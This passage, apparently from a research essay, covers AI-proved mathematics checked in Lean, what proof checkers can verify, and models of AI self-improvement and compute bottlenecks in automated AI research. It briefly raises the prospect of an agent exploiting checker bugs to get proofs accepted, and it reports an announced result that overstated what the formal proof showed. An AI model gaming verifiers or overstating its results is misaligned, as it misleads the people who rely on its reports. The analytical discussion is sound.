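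This was a much more serial project than a single burst of sampling. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt on the hypothesis, announced in August, that failed but improved a related result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the relevant points, the zeros of a certain function, lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Alpöge's own timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that the work built on, to 16 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between these months of expert guidance and the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. (One prompt can still set off thousands of parallel attempts.)

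Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) counts about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and mentions a 250,000-page version in ordinary prose that Alpöge chose not to release. Alpöge did not disclose how much computing power the work took, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). The proof is strong evidence of what a model can do with an expert's help and an exact verifier, but we can therefore learn almost nothing from it about how much of the success came from breadth.

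### What a proof checker can and can't verify

Checking the Riemann proof took far less time than finding it. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several separately written checkers accept the proof.

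This is as close to a perfect verifier as any search has had, and it removes the limit that fallible verifiers impose. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one did not hold up. But the checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found many bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, partly because AI models had become so good at finding them. An agent under pressure to produce a proof might learn to exploit such a bug, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

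A checker also can't verify that a formal theorem matches its author's description in words. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the fastest method for certain logic problems must be. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one. If those models miss the same errors as the model that wrote the proof, using more copies won't help. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes follows a different argument from its written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument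 is correct.

Even a perfect check of each step doesn't show whether the steps are leading to a solution. In November, a public project set AI agents to work on P versus NP and required every claim to pass the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, found that after about 20 hours the project had involved 117 agents and 5,369 working sessions and had produced 457 verified lemmas, but there was no sign that the problem was closer to a solution. Agents can produce true lemmas almost without end, so they need a heuristic for judging which ones are worth proving, much as a chess program needs a way to evaluate an unfinished game.

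### Thinking time in people and models

If models and people both take longer over hard problems, they might be thinking in the same way. McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes how Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, then compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote before answering. The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Of the seven types, arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the most demanding was a set of puzzles that required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new one.

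The match is striking because nobody designed the models to resemble people in this respect. But it is weak evidence that they share a method with people, because harder problems should take longer on almost any account of thought. A serial search has more candidates to try, a network settling on an answer takes longer when two are closely matched, and a person drawing samples needs more of them before one answer is clearly ahead. Similarly, the correlation between Jensen and colleagues' maze planner and human thinking times mostly disappeared once they controlled for distance to the goal.

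Token counts also don't measure breadth. A model with 200 layers and one with 20 might write the same number of tokens, and a person's response time doesn't show how many possibilities the brain weighed at each moment. De Varda adds that the models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in a form that isn't language. A more telling experiment would use problems that people find equally hard but that require different numbers of sequential steps.

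## What parallel hardware implies for the pace of AI progress

AI research is itself a search for better algorithms, data and training methods, and AI agents now do a growing share of it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Patel reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Each improvement can make the agents better at finding the next one, so the pace of progress depends partly on how much adding agents speeds up the search. *Why AI may not foom*, the post that started the LessWrong exchange, contains a simple model of this process.

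### A model of self-improvement

The model describes an AI by the quality of its software, *u*, and the amount of hardware it runs on, *h*. Its intelligence is *u* × *h*, and it finds improvements to its own software at a rate proportional to its intelligence:

d*u*/d*t* = *r* × *h* × *u*,

where *r* represents how easy improvements are to find. If the hardware stays the same, *r* × *h* is a constant, *s*, and quality grows by the same percentage every year, like savings that earn compound interest:

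*u*(*t*) = *u*(0) × e^(*st*).

Quality doubles when e^(*st*) reaches 2, which takes (ln 2)/*s*, or about 0.693/*s*, years.

To estimate *s*, the author imagines that an AI matches the world's entire AI research community in 2080, and pretends that this research began in 2000. The AI's software then embodies 80 years of research, and the AI adds another year's worth each year. That is a return of 1/80, or 1.25% a year, so quality doubles in about 55 years (the post gives 58). On these numbers, an AI that matched the whole community could still take decades to become twice as good.

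The 55-year figure comes largely from measuring quality in years of research, which makes all past progress look linear. Measuring compute efficiency instead gives a very different answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with published methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months. An AI that only matched the people behind that progress would keep doubling its efficiency at the same rate, though halving the compute a model needs does not make it twice as intelligent.

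Exponential growth also requires that improvements not get harder too quickly. The author sorts improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the software's quality. After each tier the AI works twice as fast, so growth stays steady if the next tier takes twice as much work, speeds up if it takes less than that, and slows down if it takes more. Compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, are a discouraging precedent. The post cites an estimate that compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs that work with whole numbers run only 3.3 times faster, or one doubling every 18 years. A commenter added that efficiency has a ceiling, so a program already running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double it only twice.

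The author also assumes that the AI can divide its search for improvements perfectly among its processors, and calls this a reasonable approximation. Under this assumption, the model implies that 10,000 times the hardware would cut the doubling time from 55 years to two days.

### One faster mind or many copies

In the growth model, doubling a processor's speed is equivalent to adding a second processor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, instead contrasts the returns from speed, or "serial causal depth", with those from parallelism. He does so in *New report*, a forum post that introduces the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

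A mind that runs 100 times faster does 100 days of thinking in one day, and each thought can build on all the earlier ones. A hundred copies at normal speed do the same amount of thinking in a day, but they can't split one long chain of thought among themselves, so none can follow a chain for longer than a day. The fast mind could also do the copies' tasks one after another. So for the same total amount of thinking, speed is at least as useful as copies, if the fast mind can remember everything it needs. But more processors mainly provide copies. They speed up a single mind only if they can share the work within each of its steps.

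The benefit of speed is also limited because, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, a faster mind still has to wait for the results of its experiments. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting, a mind that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it in 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast.

Copies of an AI might work together better than people do. They start with the same knowledge, and another commenter argued that they would also have the same goals and know it, so they could trust one another to an unprecedented degree. A third imagined a dozen copies of oneself studying different subjects and then discussing what they had learned.

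But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 forecasters each make errors with a typical size of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the forecasts has a typical error of 1/√100, or 0.1. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, it is

√(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 0.71,

and even a million forecasters would not bring it below 0.70. A company can reduce this problem by giving the copies different information or different approaches to try, as OpenAI did when it set groups of agents to prove opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem.

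### How groups of people solve problems

Yudkowsky thinks it needs explaining why human groups gain so little from their size. He discusses a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played "the World" over the internet. More than 50,000 people voted on the World's moves, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

Kasparov versus the World is only one game, and voting is a poor way to combine chess analysis. The World also played far better than most of its members could have alone, although the advisers may deserve much of the credit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that numbers helped so little because a new member of a team of 5,000 will spend most of the time on moves that others have already considered. The commenter thought computers would do better because a program can assign each processor its own part of the search tree.

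Another commenter guessed that a team's output grows nearly in proportion to its size up to five people, and that the returns fall off sharply in much larger groups. A 2006 experiment by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues suggests that returns can fall off sooner. Students had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing sums and receiving the answers in letters. Groups of three needed fewer attempts than the best of three people working alone, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. A fourth person has little to do in this puzzle because each sum depends on what the solver learned from the last one.

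The type of problem matters for people, as it did for the teams of AI agents that excelled at financial analysis and failed at Minecraft. Another commenter distinguished between averaging estimates, where a few hundred people provide nearly all the benefit, and searching a huge space of possible solutions, where each additional person still raises the chance of finding the best one. AI research involves a lot of this kind of search, but someone still has to decide where to search.

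### The economists' version

Economists usually allow for duplicated effort by assuming that research output grows as the number of researchers raised to some power below one. With a power of 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce 3.2 times as much (10^0.5). With a power of 0.3, they produce twice as much. The last column applies the same powers to the AI in the post's example, treating 10,000 times the hardware as 10,000 times as many researchers.

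| Power | Output of 10 times the researchers | Output of 10,000 times the researchers | Doubling time at first, with 10,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfectly parallel) | 10 | 10,000 | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 100 | 7 months |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 16 | 3.5 years |

A power below one also makes steady growth harder to maintain. With a power of 0.5, an AI equivalent to twice as many researchers produces only 1.41 times as much. To keep progress from slowing down, each tier of improvements can then take at most 41% more work than the last, compared with 100% more at a power of one.

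The power is hard to measure, because the number of researchers usually grows slowly while the problems they work on get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The researchers may have duplicated one another's work, the remaining improvements may have been harder to find, or both. The difference matters for AI because, if a company suddenly adds a million agents, duplicated effort limits what they achieve in the first month, while harder problems slow them down later.

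An estimate from human research might also be too low for AI agents, because a company can copy its best agent, while a growing field may have to hire less able people. People also share what they know slowly, through talks and papers. An agent can pass on a complete record of its work almost instantly, though other agents still need time to read it.

One recent proposal is specific to AI companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

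(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, ten times the labour with the same compute would produce about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both would produce ten times the progress. All of the diminishing returns therefore come from a shortage of compute and none from duplicated effort. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

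### Whether compute limits automated research

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and every trial takes processors and time. A million AI researchers with the same computers as before might soon have a long queue of untested ideas. The current dispute is about how much this would slow them down.

In Greenblatt's model, extra labour always helps, because researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. A stricter view is that some of the work has to wait for experiments. If that part is a fifth of the total, Amdahl's law means that extra labour can speed up research at most fivefold.

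| Research labour, with the same compute | Speed-up in Greenblatt's model | Speed-up with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 5.0 |

The two views give almost the same predictions up to about ten times the labour, but their predictions differ enormously beyond that. Today's companies are still near the top of the table, so evidence from them can't settle what would happen after full automation.

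The best such evidence comes from METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. It spent three months inside Anthropic and, as Patel reports, concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster. Davidson adds that METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but he considers it very plausible that progress will later be capped at several times today's pace.

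Outsiders can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli gives one reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration: if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, compared with METR's 80%.

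The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On a public index that combines many tests, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic was catching up, and agents may have contributed little to its faster progress. This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's earlier change.

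Direct estimates of how far labour can replace compute are inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two economic models to data from four AI companies. Labour could replace compute fairly easily in the first but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of the best AI models. This growth matters because testing an idea at full size takes more compute as AI models get larger.

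Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would miss most of the benefit of such methods. Past progress could then make automated research look more promising than it is, because part of that progress would have come from using larger computers. Davidson thinks this effect is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

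### The fall in pretraining loss

A sharp acceleration in 2026 might seem to show that large numbers of agents are already speeding up research. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The figures describe the models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is a form of pretraining loss, and it is lower when a model gives more probability to the words or symbols that come next.

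Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that OpenAI's models assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards. METR now estimates that the loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

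We can't tell from these numbers how much of the acceleration came from parallel effort. Loss measures the result of research and training, and more compute, better data, better ideas from a few people, or thousands of agents would all lower it in the same way. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute and labour went into each model.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on agents. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of compute available for larger models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as one would expect if gw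 is right. A recovery after a long delay would produce a steep line for a while, and there is less than a year of data after the break. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

According to Techkoll, the acceleration is also missing from two broader indexes of what finished models can do. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so their abilities can improve while their loss hardly changes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve.

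### Forecasts from November 2026

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the progress in mathematics, where AI models have solved hundreds of open problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from different areas. They show little sign of being able to ask deep new questions, but Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work and don't need to understand why. That is a reasonable point about the skills required, but agents can't test ideas in AI research as quickly or with as little computing power as in mathematics. A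 proof checker can test a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of processors.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the two guests disagree about how much AI could speed up progress by repeatedly improving its own software with a fixed supply of compute. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years such a feedback loop will compress something like ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of this rapid loop above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

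### What depends on how people think

Most of this dispute doesn't depend on whether human thought is a parallel search, a serial one or something else. METR's measurements and the two pretraining curves concern companies and models. Human researchers enter the growth model only as a measure of how much research gets done. Whether compute limits experiments depends on the kind of experiment.

Estimates of the returns to adding researchers depend on human limitations, mainly in how people communicate and divide their work, so they could be wrong for AI agents even if each agent thought exactly as a person does.

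Predictions about AI that are based on the brain depend on whether the brain works by parallel search. Yudkowsky reads the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue became more useful over time, presumably because its wiring improved. To infer from this what extra processors would do for an AI, we need to know how the brain used the extra tissue. If it tried more candidates at once, the calculations about search trees apply, and even a thousandfold increase would let it look only a few steps further ahead. Those calculations are little help in estimating the gain if the brain instead stored more patterns or settled on better interpretations.
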